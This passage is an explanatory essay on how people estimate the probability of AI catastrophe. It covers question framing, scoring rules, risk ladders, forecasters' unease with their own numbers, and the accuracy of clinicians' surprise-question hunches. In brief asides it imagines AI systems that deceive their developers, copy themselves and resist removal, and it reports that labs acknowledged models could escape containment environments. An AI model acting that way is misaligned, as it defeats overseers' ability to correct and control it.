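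Most published estimates come from specialists, so it matters a lot whether their answers would shift too. As of September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Readers debated the question in the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One suspected that the well-known expert estimates were a product of the percentage format, and imagined a world in which the standard figure for the median AI expert was 1 in 50,000. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts had settled views before they arrived and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The first reader agreed that the effect would be smaller, but pointed out that the public's estimates had dropped by nearly six orders of magnitude, so experts could be a hundred times less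 affected and still lower their answers several-thousand-fold.

Some of the tournament's own data support the employee. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, calculated the annual risk of AI extinction implied by each of 163 participants' forecasts. Over the whole period from 2023 to 2100, the implied risk runs from about 1 in a million at the 5th percentile to about 37% at the 95th. The lowest answer above zero was roughly 1 in 100 billion. Seven people, six of them superforecasters, gave exactly zero, presumably meaning a negligible risk. So at least some participants could express very small probabilities without a list of remote events to prompt them, and someone who has already answered 1 in a million has less room to lower their estimate after seeing such a list.

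Other evidence suggests that expertise offers limited protection against the effects of how a question is asked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI researchers for the probability of a milestone by a given year, and others for the year by which it would reach a given probability. The two versions are logically equivalent, but the groups' answers differed on every prediction question. Grace and colleagues still split their respondents between the two versions in 2023. These questions concerned dates, and the shifts were far smaller than 600,000-fold.

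Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, who chaired the American competition regulator. As he recalled it, Khan told a podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI and would lean towards a lower risk. When the host asked if she meant zero, she said, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Khan apparently considered 15% low, but someone else might express the same attitude as 0.1%.

The ranges a questionnaire offers can have a similar influence. The audience at the Harvard event picked from ranges, whereas the AI researchers could type any number. Kestin and Soares list this difference among the likely reasons the audience gave much higher answers, along with the audience's choice to attend a talk about extinction.

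A cleaner experiment, mostly proposed by one of the readers, would vary the format and the examples separately. Some respondents would see tiny probabilities written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and others would see fairly likely events written as "1 in X", such as 1 in 9 for two people in a room of ten sharing a birthday. If only the first group gave very low answers, the cause would be the examples, and if only the second group did, it would be the format.

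### Finding out which format is more accurate

Even that experiment wouldn't show which answers were closer to the truth. To find out, researchers need to ask about unlikely events whose frequencies they know. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) set out the institute's plan to test whether forecasters can tell very small probabilities apart. Part of the plan was to give them a known risk, such as lightning, and ask only whether their estimate was higher or lower. Karger reported in 2024 that an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, with a few hundred people so far, had found that some ways of asking produced more accurate low-probability forecasts than others, but he didn't know if the result would hold up.

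Researchers also have to score the answers in a way that separates small probabilities. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, compare two rules. If *f* is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, the Brier score is 2 × (1 − *f*)², and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of *f*, and closer to zero is better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 2%, another gives it 1 in 30 million, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 1.92 and 2.00, but their logarithmic scores are −3.9 and −17.2. The logarithmic score gives a heavy penalty to a forecaster who was almost certain and wrong, and an infinite penalty to one who said the event was impossible.

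Under the logarithmic rule, researchers would need hundreds of resolved questions of this kind before the scores could reliably favour either forecaster. Each time the event doesn't happen, the 2% forecaster loses about 0.02 points and the other loses practically nothing. When it does happen, the other loses 13.3 points more than the 2% forecaster. Over many questions, the two score equally if such events happen about once in 660 times.

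A small test with real outcomes shows that a format can help for the wrong reason. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) collected forecasts about the 2022 epidemic, some of them on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the last. This scale made the forecasts much more uncertain, which "saved" some of them because the true values turned out much larger than people had thought most likely. Six questions are too few to show that logarithmic scales work better in general.

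### People can rank risks better than they can measure them

Psychologists had met the same problem with ordinary causes of death. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) covered 41 causes, from smallpox, which killed nobody in the United States, to all diseases combined. In one experiment, the researchers told people how many Americans died each year from one cause and asked them to estimate the figures for the other forty. One group heard that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000, and another that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were roughly correct, but the electrocution group generally gave lower estimates for the other causes. This is called anchoring, which means staying too close to a starting value.

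Another of their experiments comes very close to using a ladder. They showed 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, who picked the more likely cause in each pair and said how many times more likely it was. People could usually identify the more common cause if it was at least twice as common, but there were some glaring exceptions.

| Commoner cause | Less common cause | True ratio | Students who chose correctly | Students' typical ratio |
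|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | All accidents | 1.85 to 1 | 20% | Accidents 25 times commoner |
| Asthma | Tornadoes | 21 to 1 | 42% | Tornadoes 3 times commoner |
| Lightning | Botulism | 52 to 1 | 37% | Botulism 3 times commoner |
| Motor vehicle accidents | Diabetes | 1.4 to 1 | 99% | Motor accidents 356 times commoner |

The last row is a reason for caution about ladders in particular, because nearly every student had the order right but the typical answer still overstated the ratio about 250-fold. A forecaster who is sure that AI catastrophe is less likely than a car accident may likewise have no idea whether it is half as likely or a thousandth as likely.

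People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They also exaggerated the frequency of some individual causes, which Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed partly to how vivid, memorable or well publicised those causes were. Warning people about these biases didn't help them correct their estimates. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) revisits the conclusion about dramatic risks and argues that the bias lies in the media rather than in people's minds. Either explanation could apply to AI takeover, since few possible causes of death are more dramatic and most people know of it only from films and news stories.

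If the general tendency to overestimate rare events extends to AI, it would make a very small risk look larger than it is. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe this tendency as unstable, because people put too much weight on a tiny probability when a question draws their attention to it and often ignore it otherwise. A gut check draws attention to the probability in the same way. A reader of the institute's plan made the related point that people who believe something has a one in 100 million chance are far more likely to write one in 100,000 than the reverse, because hardly anyone thinks about one in 100 million events. This doesn't show that 5% is too high, since nobody has established that AI catastrophe is a rare event.

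### Planes, revolvers and reactors

Public arguments about AI usually compare its risk to something much more alarming than a coin toss. In the best-known comparison, published in The New York Times in March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it put the chance of a fatal crash at 10%. They took the figure from a survey of AI researchers.

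Almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, or even a 5%, 1% or 0.1% chance, so a reader's refusal can't help them decide which of these numbers fits AI. It shows only whether they would accept a given risk, not how likely that risk is. Someone who recoils from the plane and then lowers their AI estimate from 10% to 2%, because 10% "can't be right", is treating the fact that a risk is unacceptable as evidence that it is unlikely.

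The risk people accept also depends on what they stand to gain and what their alternatives are. A patient may choose a treatment with a 5% chance of killing them if the disease will probably kill them anyway, but a passenger facing the same risk on a flight can take another one. People who think AI will soon cure most diseases see humanity's position as closer to the patient's, while people who think AI could wait see it as closer to the passenger's. The two groups could agree on the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

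In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century at one in six and compared it to Russian roulette. He put the risk from AI alone at one in ten. Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers and the roll of a die are both accurate ways to picture a one in six chance. If a forecaster finds an estimate about right when it is compared to a die roll but outrageous when it is compared to Russian roulette, the difference can't be about probability, because the probability is the same.

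Safety limits for technology set out how much risk is acceptable. The American nuclear regulator aims for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor per year of an accident that damages the core. Carlsmith's 5% by 2070, spread evenly, is about 1 in 950 a year, which is ten times higher, for a far worse outcome. Someone might fairly conclude that society tolerates risks from AI that it would not tolerate from a power station, but the comparison is not evidence about whether 1 in 950 is correct. It also depends on the unit. The United States has more than 90 reactors, so if each of them only just met the target, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be around 1 in 110 a year. Such an accident might kill nobody, which also matters when comparing it with an AI catastrophe.

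In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the name "Compton constant" for the probability that a race to build artificial general intelligence ends in humans losing control of the Earth. Tegmark put it above 90% and urged AI companies to calculate their own. The name refers to Arthur Compton, who helped to lead the wartime atomic bomb project when some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere alight. In the account that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of this had been higher than about three in a million, and the calculations came out lower. People often retell the story as if three in a million were his estimate, which confuses the risk he expected with the risk he would accept.

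Compton's original figure was a limit on the risk he would accept, while Tegmark's constant is an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Comparing them is legitimate when deciding what to do, and a 5% estimate is nearly 17,000 times Compton's limit. But the limit is no reason to revise the estimate. The physicists could also work from the known behaviour of nuclei, while an AI company would have to rely on guesses like Carlsmith's.

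Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock think forecasters should keep the question of how likely a catastrophe is strictly separate from the question of how much risk is acceptable. Some people argue that underestimating an existential risk is a much worse mistake than overestimating it, and that the rules for scoring forecasts should reflect this. The three researchers reply that this judgement belongs after the forecast, when officials decide what to do with it. They think that if officials ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should teach them why smaller risks matter and leave the forecast alone. One person can separate the questions on paper by writing down how likely they think the catastrophe is, then the highest risk they would accept and for what benefit. Their reaction to a comparison with a plane or a revolver belongs with the second answer.

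### Building a fair ladder

A forecaster who wants to judge likelihood needs a list of familiar risks that doesn't bias the answer. The list should have entries at every scale, because respondents given a short list tend to choose its lowest entry, whatever it is. The institute's ten examples reached down to 1 in 10 million, which would suit a sceptic and probably unsettle anyone who had started at 5%. A list that stopped at 1 in 100 would do the reverse. A good list should also offer "less likely than all of these" and "more likely than all of these", so that respondents whose estimates fall outside its range don't have to choose the nearest entry.

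The risks being compared should cover the same period and the same kind of subject. The 1 in 300,000 risk of dying by lightning is one person's risk over a lifetime. Across more than 300 million Americans, it amounts to about a thousand deaths, so it is practically certain that someone will die this way. A forecaster can make the comparison fair by considering their own risk of death. If they expect to be alive in 2070, a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction by then is roughly a 5% chance that AI kills them, which is five times an American's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash.

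Probabilities also go out of date. According to the 1978 study, lightning killed 52 in every 100 million Americans a year, or about 1 in 26,000 over 75 years. That is more than ten times the figure the institute used. Entries that aren't risks need checking too. America has about 3.6 million births a year and a new president every six years or so, so a newborn's chance of becoming president is closer to 1 in 20 million than 1 in 10 million.

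Other ways for humanity to end resemble AI catastrophe, but the man-made ones are poor points of comparison because they have no agreed probabilities. A few natural ones have some record to estimate from. *Extinction of the human species* counts five mass extinctions in the last 500 million years, or about one chance in a million per century. A 2022 estimate based on craters on the Moon put the chance of an extinction-sized asteroid strike at 1 in 300 million over the next hundred years. For engineered diseases, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.01%, while Ord's figure for existential catastrophe by 2120 was about 3.3%. A forecaster who placed AI "just above engineered diseases" could therefore arrive at a figure near 0.01% or one above 3%.

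Comparison risks chosen because they are dreaded, such as plane crashes, or trivial, such as falling fridges, provoke feelings that have nothing to do with probability. Freeman and colleagues warn that people can find comparisons between very different risks unhelpful or even manipulative. In their surveys, telling people the likelihood of other dangers was less useful than showing them how the same danger varied with age and health. They also describe earlier research on risk ladders as inconsistent, so even a well-made ladder is unlikely to settle much.

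Runs of coin tosses avoid most of these problems. Each extra head halves the probability, a run can be any length, and coin tosses don't frighten people. The right-hand column below shows estimates close to the probability of each run, although they describe different events and deadlines.

| Heads in a row | Probability | Estimates at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Geoffrey Irving, extinction, no deadline |
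| 4 | 6.3% | Carlsmith in 2021, by 2070 |
| 5 | 3.1% | Median AI expert in the 2022 tournament, extinction by 2100 |
| 8 | 0.39% | Median superforecaster in the same tournament |
| 10 | 0.1% | Sceptics in the 2023 follow-up, by 2100 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 5th percentile of tournament participants (Grilo) |
| 22 | 1 in 4.2 million | David Thorstad, by 2070 |
| 25 | 1 in 34 million | Public survey with examples, by 2100 |

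The forecaster covers the right-hand column, then asks how many heads in a row would be as likely as AI catastrophe by their chosen date. They should compare only how likely the two events are, since a catastrophe will feel more shocking than an equally likely run of heads. The answer will be imprecise. People comparing causes of death needed a twofold difference in frequency to tell reliably which was more common. That difference equals one coin toss, and a forecaster comparing coin tosses with AI catastrophe should allow a margin of several. Three tosses either way from Carlsmith's 5% gives a range from 0.6% to 40%.

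The forecaster can also repeat the institute's follow-up on themselves by placing AI catastrophe on a ladder of risks from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,000, and a few weeks later on one from 1 in 2 to 1 in a billion. If they place it at about 1 in 30 both times, they have a feeling about the level of risk that they can compare with a calculated estimate. If they place it near the bottom both times, they have learned only that they think AI catastrophe is unlikely, and they still have no reason to prefer 1% to 1 in a million.

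## Finding out what discomfort with a number is about

A forecaster can multiply the premises carefully, compare the result with the chance of tossing several heads in a row, and still feel that the number is wrong. The feeling alone doesn't show what is wrong, because several causes produce much the same discomfort, and only some of them are reasons to change the estimate.

| Cause of the unease | Typical thought | Does it bear on the probability? |
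|---|---|---|
| The calculation leaves something out | "Governments would step in long before that." | Yes. The forecaster should add the missing consideration and recalculate. |
| The argument is long and its flaw won't show itself | "I can't refute this, but I couldn't refute the last clever argument either." | Yes. It is a reason to move some way towards what the forecaster would believe without the argument. |
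| The conclusion is strange | "Things like that don't happen." | A little. Most strange predictions fail, but the premises may already allow for this. |
| The outcome is frightening | "I can't bear to think about it." | No. Fear bears on what to do about the risk. |
| Other people might laugh | "My colleagues would think I'd lost my mind." | No, although the colleagues' reasons for laughing might be evidence. |

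### When unease accompanies a real mistake

People sometimes feel more uneasy about an answer when it is wrong. In *Feelings of error in reasoning*, Gangemi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Mancini (2014) gave 145 Italian students a version of a famous puzzle. An envelope and a stamp cost €1.10 together, and the stamp costs €1 more than the envelope. Most people answer that the envelope costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Only 30% of the students solved it. Without being told whether they were right, the students then rated, from 0 to 24, any unpleasant sense that they had not solved the problem as they should. Those who were wrong averaged 16.5, compared with 8.8 for those who were right.

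The students who got the puzzle right still felt far more uneasy about it than about an easy sum, where unease averaged about 2. So difficulty causes some unease even when the answer is correct, and few questions are harder than estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. When another 148 students only had to choose between 5 and 10 cents, the gap was smaller, with averages of 14.2 and 11.3, and scores within each group typically varied by four or five points either way. The feeling also didn't lead most students to the right answer.

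Discomfort can also be a response to the wrong feature of a problem. Many people accept the invalid argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. They notice that something is wrong when the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that humans are flowers. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, argue that this sort of discomfort can come from surface features and beliefs about the conclusion, without any sense of the argument's logic. Someone who finds human extinction absurd may therefore search hard for flaws in an argument that it will happen, and overlook the same flaws in an argument for safety.

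Psychologists have studied the opposite sensation, a "feeling of rightness", for longer. In 2011 Valerie Thompson and two colleagues asked people to answer reasoning problems quickly, rate how right the answer felt, and then answer again with as much time as they liked. The more right the first answer felt, the less time people spent rethinking it and the less often they changed it. *Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) reports the same pattern for tasks from simple to complex. The feeling is much worse at predicting accuracy, with a correlation that is modest on simple tasks and can be zero on hard ones.

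The feeling that an answer is right mostly depends on how easily the answer came to mind. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, found that the time people took to enter an answer didn't affect this feeling. Irrelevant numbers also affect it. In the experiments in *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness* (Wang and Thompson, 2019), people judged whether 32 logical arguments were valid, and after each answer they saw a question containing a random percentage. High percentages made people surer of answers they had already given, but no less likely to want another try.

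Some discomfort with a product of eleven probabilities may arise only because it comes to mind more slowly, and in a less familiar form, than a figure such as 5%. The experiments also suggest that a comfortable number needs checking at least as much as an uncomfortable one, because people stop looking for mistakes once an answer feels right.

### How liking and dread alter judged risk

*The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) uses "affect" to mean the sense of goodness or badness that people attach to a thing, often before they have thought about it. The affect heuristic is the use of this sense to judge something else, such as how risky a technology is. The more people like a technology, the more useful and the less dangerous they tend to judge it. In reality, usefulness and safety needn't go together, since people tolerate dangerous things mainly when those things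 are useful.

In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) had 54 psychology students rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half the students had only roughly five seconds for each rating, which left little time for analysis. For a typical item, the correlation across students between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the other. When the researchers instead correlated each student's ratings across the items, the gap was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and only approached statistical significance.

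A second experiment changed people's feelings directly, by giving them favourable or unfavourable information about a technology. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, who rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading a short text. When the text described large benefits, people lowered their estimate of the risk, although they had read nothing about risk. Texts describing small benefits didn't raise the estimate. The replication doesn't show whether feeling caused this, because people may have reasoned that a very useful technology is probably well managed.

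A person's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe could fall after they read that AI will cure cancer. Under Carlsmith's argument it should, if anything, rise, because his second premise concerns the incentives to build dangerous systems, which grow with AI's benefits.

Feelings can push the same person's estimate up or down. A forecaster who feels that 5% is "too high" may only be used to normal life, where extinction by machine sounds like fiction, and one who feels that it is "too low" may be feeling dread. Efendic and colleagues also found some evidence that the link between people's judgments of risk and benefit depended on their current mood, which is a reason to repeat the check on another day.

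### Sempere turns a feeling into objections

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, felt uneasy when people around him gave figures such as 80% for the chance of catastrophe by 2070. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), he tried to put the feeling into words and ended up with three main objections.

He distrusted long arguments built on imprecise concepts. Much of the early case for AI risk imagined idealised reasoning machines, or a far stronger version of Eurisko, a decades-old program. Today's AI systems work differently, and he wasn't sure which fears about those imagined machines, such as alien values or a hunger for world domination, still applied. Other arguments showed that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous, which is little help in predicting the next ten years. He compared these long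 arguments to the case for a land value tax, which in theory distorts nobody's decisions because nobody can make more land. That case looks sound, but somebody has to measure what the land is worth, and that step may introduce inefficiency.

He also worried about how the arguments had reached him. A small, clever community had spent years building the case for danger, and no comparable group had spent years on the case against. A fellow forecaster compared this to Christian apologetics, where people who find the case silly leave, so those who stay to argue are mostly sympathisers and seem to win every debate. The forecaster noted that such a view can still be true. But this selection affects how much a person should infer from meeting ten good arguments for danger and only two against.

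Sempere's last objection concerned social pressure. He felt that his circle expected him to accept Soares's criticism of Carlsmith's method outright. He preferred to divide his probability between two explanations of Carlsmith's low figure, that the method was biased and that the disaster really does need several things to go wrong. He had also taken part in a rationality camp that was linked until 2019 to CFAR, the organisation behind Murphyjitsu. He thought that isolating people from their ordinary lives made them receptive to new ideas, "whether they are right or wrong". An instructor told him that the camp had since separated from CFAR and was trying to reduce the problem. Such pressure doesn't make a belief false, but if twenty friends all raised their estimates at the same workshop, their agreement is little more evidence than one person's opinion.

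Sempere proposed a way to adjust an estimate for doubts about the model that produced it. The forecaster asks how likely the model is to be roughly right, and how high the risk would be if it isn't. If the model gives 80%, and the forecaster has 40% confidence in it and would otherwise say 5%, the adjusted estimate is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 5% = 35%. Doubt can also raise a very low estimate. If the model gives 0.01%, and the forecaster has 90% confidence in it and would otherwise say 5%, the result is about 0.5%, fifty times the model's figure.

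He settled on about 40% for power-seeking systems becoming feasible by 2070 and about 10% for catastrophe. If both figures cover the same period, they imply a 25% chance of catastrophe once such systems are feasible, compared with 7.7% from Carlsmith's 2021 estimate. So his unease was about near-certainty and timing, and he was more worried than Carlsmith was about the systems themselves.

Sempere worried that his exercise of putting feelings into words could produce rationalisations, and he thought he might want to give weight to the unease itself as well as to the reasons he had found for it. He may be right, but a stated objection can be checked against evidence, while someone who records only "80% feels wrong" has nothing to reconsider. For example, his doubt about whether the old fears applied to modern AI was reasonable in 2023, but by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged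 that their models could break out of the environments meant to contain them.

He also wondered if he had made himself immune to other people's arguments, since he now suspected the process that selected them. He saw three ways to address this: making predictions to see which way of thinking forecast AI progress better, trying the newest models himself, and deferring to people he trusted for independent reasons.

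### Robins turns a feeling into a multiplier

In June 2025 Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, assigned probabilities to eleven claims compiled by the podcaster Liron Shapira, each a possible reason to think that AI won't destroy humanity. His probabilities implied a 37.5% chance of catastrophe. This seemed far too high to him, so he adjusted it with three "Bayes factors" and arrived at 3.38%.

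| Robins's reason for lowering the estimate | Factor |
|---|---|
| Earlier predictions of humanity's doom have failed | 0.75 |
| Superforecasters give very low estimates | 0.2 |
| AI developers and senior officials don't seem alarmed | 0.6 |
| All three multiplied together | 0.09 |

A Bayes factor, or likelihood ratio, is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Updating on the evidence multiplies the claim's odds by this factor. Robins went from 37.5% (odds of 0.6 to 1) to 3.38% (odds of 0.035 to 1), which multiplied the odds by about 1/17. His three factors together justify multiplying them by 0.09, or about 1/11, which gives odds of 0.054 to 1 and a probability of 5.1%. He got 3.38% because he applied the factors to the probability instead of the odds, so no evidence supports the further drop from 5.1%.

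To justify a factor of 1/17, the evidence would have to be 17 times as probable in a world that AI won't destroy as in one that it will. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira interviewed Robins and pressed him on his first reason, that humanity has never gone extinct. People in both worlds would look back and see this, so it can't favour either world. Robins conceded that his argument was "not properly Bayesian reasoning", though he still wanted to count the observation somewhere.

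The superforecasters' low figure is better evidence, but Robins used the 0.12% from the 2023 follow-up study, which had recruited those participants because they were sceptical, so they would have given a low estimate whether or not catastrophe was coming. The median of 0.38% from the 2022 tournament avoids that problem, but a factor of 0.2 still assumes that superforecasters would be a fifth as likely to give such a low estimate if catastrophe were coming. Nobody has tested whether their estimates are that informative about events decades away. The three reasons also overlap. If superforecasters gave low estimates partly because past prophecies had failed and insiders weren't alarmed, multiplying all three factors counts the same facts twice.

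Shapira then asked Robins to ignore the arithmetic and give his intuitive answer, which was 3%. Robins recognised that this might look like motivated reasoning, but he thought the factors had shaped his intuition rather than the reverse. Either could be true. Before he started, he had believed the risk was between 1% and 5%, and he chose the factors after seeing how far the model's answer was from that range. He could have tested himself by choosing them before he multiplied the probabilities. By the end of the interview he had changed several inputs and moved to 8%.

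A low gut answer can also reflect a general habit of guessing low. *Deliberation in Guesstimation* found that people's gut answers to numerical questions were typically about a sixth of the true value, while their answers after deliberation were only about 15% too low. Deliberation improved 63% of the answers. People could work out these quantities in steps, so the comparison with a probability of catastrophe is loose.

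When Robins recalculated in 2026, his model gave 42.2%. He dropped two of the three factors because he had decided that the failed prophecies came mostly from people with little connection to the relevant science, and because insiders had begun to warn the public. He called his earlier trust in the insiders' silence naive. He still used the superforecasters' estimate, but he replaced their factor with an average that gave 60% weight to their 0.88% and 40% to his own 42.2%, and got 17.42%.

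If he had applied the old multiplier of 0.09 to the new model, he would have got 3.8%. Almost all of the rise from 3.38% therefore came from how he treated his doubts rather than from new beliefs about AI. He acknowledged that the new figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, with the same weights, gives 4.9%. The superforecasters had also answered a different question, about an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

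### Testing for the cause

The forecaster can start by going back through the calculation to find where the unease begins. Someone using Carlsmith's premises might accept the first four but doubt the fifth, that the problem grows until it disempowers nearly everyone, because they think governments would act after the first trillion dollars of damage. They can then check whether they already allowed for that when they gave the premise 40%. Robins was uncomfortable with the total. When every step seems reasonable and only the product seems wrong, a missing consideration is less likely to be the cause, although the forecaster could still have missed one that belongs to none of the steps.

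It also helps to ask whether the opposite result would have felt as bad. If Robins's model had produced 0.5%, would he have looked for three reasons to multiply it by ten? Shapira suggested that the two of them could easily have thought of factors that pushed the estimate back up. Before correcting an estimate, a forecaster can list as many reasons to raise it as to lower it. Some asymmetry is legitimate, because a person with good grounds for expecting 3% should be more surprised by 37.5% than by 0.5%, but the asymmetry is suspicious if they can't say what those grounds were.

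Fear is easier to detect if the forecaster changes how horrible the outcome is but keeps the mechanism the same. The forecaster imagines AI systems that deceive their developers, copy themselves widely and resist every attempt to remove them, but then do nothing worse than occupy 1% of the world's computers forever. If 10% seems reasonable for this version and outrageous for the one that ends in extinction, the forecaster is objecting to the ending. They may have a good reason, since people would fight much harder to prevent extinction than to recover some computers, and they should include that reason in the calculation. If they can't find a reason, the objection probably comes from horror or a sense of absurdity. The test also works for someone who feels that an estimate is too low. If the milder version seems unlikely to them and the deadly version seems almost certain, dread is probably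 inflating their estimate of the deadly version, because it requires everything in the milder one and more.

To test for embarrassment, a forecaster can imagine that the colleagues they most respect have all reached the same number. Relief at this thought could come from no longer risking ridicule, or from the agreement itself, which would be evidence if the colleagues had worked independently. To tell these apart, the forecaster can imagine that the colleagues still disagree but will never see the estimate. If the unease goes away, it was about being seen to hold the view. If it remains, the forecaster may be troubled by what the colleagues know, and can ask them for their reasons. Which numbers feel embarrassing depends on the company. An economist might be embarrassed by 10%, while Sempere felt pushed towards higher numbers by people who regarded 10% as complacent.

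Some unease will remain after all of these changes. If the forecaster can find no missing premise, would be equally troubled by a low number reached in the same way, and doesn't care who knows the estimate, the most likely cause is distrust of the argument itself. Sempere's calculation can represent that distrust as a probability that the model is wrong.

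## How hunches have done where outcomes could be checked

In a few fields, people record their hunches and later compare them with what happened, so researchers can measure how much weight those hunches deserve. Doctors have done this on a large scale with a question much like the surprise check.

### Would you be surprised if this patient died?

The surprise question is "Would you be surprised if this person died within the next year?" Clinicians tend to overestimate how long their patients will live, and the question is meant to avoid this by having them consider whether death is possible instead of whether it is likely. A clinician who answers no has a reason to discuss the patient's wishes and arrange palliative care.

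*The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* (Gupta, Burgess and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 56 groups of patients, 68,829 people in all. Clinicians had said whether they would be surprised if each patient died. They had answered no for 69% of the patients who died (the question's sensitivity) and yes for 69% of those who lived (its specificity). Of the patients whose deaths they said wouldn't surprise them, 40% died, compared with 11% of the others.

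So the answers are only modestly informative. Davis (2024), in *The Surprise Question*, discusses a study of older patients in which "not surprised" was about 2.3 times as common for those who died as for those who lived. He calls the question a weak prognostic tool when clinicians use it alone. The pooled figures imply a similar ratio, about 2.2.

Results also varied widely between the studies behind these averages. In one group of American lung patients, clinicians foresaw only two of 16 deaths within a month. Doctors treating 1,411 cancer patients in Japan, Korea and Taiwan foresaw 636 of 674 deaths within three days, but they also said death wouldn't surprise them for 543 of the 737 patients who survived that period. The patients differed, and the doctors probably also disagreed about how likely a death must be to be unsurprising.

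Two of the larger studies measured how often patients died when their clinicians said a death would or wouldn't surprise them. Owusuaa, van der Padt-Pruijsten and colleagues (2022), in *Development of a Clinical Prediction Model for 1-Year Mortality*, followed 867 Dutch patients with advanced cancer. About 18% of those whose deaths would have surprised their clinicians died within the year, compared with about 63% of the rest. Ouchi, Strout and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Emergency Clinicians' Assessment of Mortality Risk With Actual 1-Month Mortality*, studied 10,737 older people admitted through an emergency department. Patients died within a month after 7% of the visits where death would have surprised the clinician, and after 21% of the visits where it wouldn't have.

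"I would be surprised" covered groups of patients with a 7% and an 18% chance of dying, so someone who would be surprised by an AI catastrophe has not ruled out either probability. "I wouldn't be surprised" is just as imprecise, since four out of five emergency department patients described that way were still alive a month later.

The share of flagged patients who die also depends on how common death is in the group. *The utility of the surprise question* (van Lummel, Ietswaard and colleagues, 2022) combined 59 studies and found a sensitivity of 71.4% and a specificity of 74%. With those figures, 47.8% of flagged patients would die in a group where a quarter of patients die, but only 12.6% in a group where 5% do. When an outcome is rare, most alarms can be false even if the person raising them has some skill.

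Overall accuracy is a poor measure for the same reason. On average about 12% of the patients in these studies died, so a clinician who always predicted survival would have missed every death but still been right 88% of the time, more often than clinicians who used the question.

### What the hunch adds to the data

To check a calculated estimate against a hunch, it helps to know whether the hunch adds information the calculation missed. Researchers can test this by predicting deaths from medical data alone, and then from the same data plus the clinician's answer. They score each set of predictions by how often, in a pair of patients, the one who died, or died sooner, had the higher predicted risk. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

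In the Dutch cancer study, the surprise question alone scored 0.69, and clinical data such as age, type of cancer, weight loss and breathlessness scored 0.70. Combining them gave 0.76, so each contained information the other lacked. Adding blood tests raised the score to 0.78. Ouchi and colleagues found a smaller gain from combining clinicians' answers with clinical data in the emergency department, where clinicians were usually meeting the patient for the first time.

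In *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model*, Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues (2022) compared human judgement with a far stronger calculation. At an American cancer centre, 74 oncologists and other clinicians answered a three-month version of the surprise question about 2,041 patients whose cancer had spread. A model trained on the records of 28,484 earlier patients made predictions about the same patients, which the clinicians couldn't see.

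| Study | Outcome | Hunch alone | Data alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owusuaa and colleagues | Death within a year | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Ouchi and colleagues | Death within a month | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Zachariah and colleagues | Death within three months | 0.60 | 0.81 | Not calculated |

The table is a little unfair to the clinicians, because a yes-or-no answer can only sort patients into two groups, while a model can rank all of them. Zachariah and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by setting the model's threshold so that it and the clinicians caught the same share of deaths, about 30%. Of the patients the clinicians flagged, 35% died within three months, compared with 60% of those the model flagged.

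The clinicians were also slow to change their minds. When some patients changed treatment during the study, the clinicians answered the question about them again. They revised their answer for 31 patients, although the correct answer had changed for 155. A gut feeling about someone's prospects may form early and then not change, and a forecaster who formed a feeling about AI years ago could have the same problem.

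Agreement between hunch and model was informative. When both flagged a patient, 69% died, although these patients accounted for only an eighth of all deaths. The model's advantage came largely from patients very close to death. When the researchers left out visits in the last 36 days of life, hunch and model did about equally well.

### A feeling that something is wrong with a child

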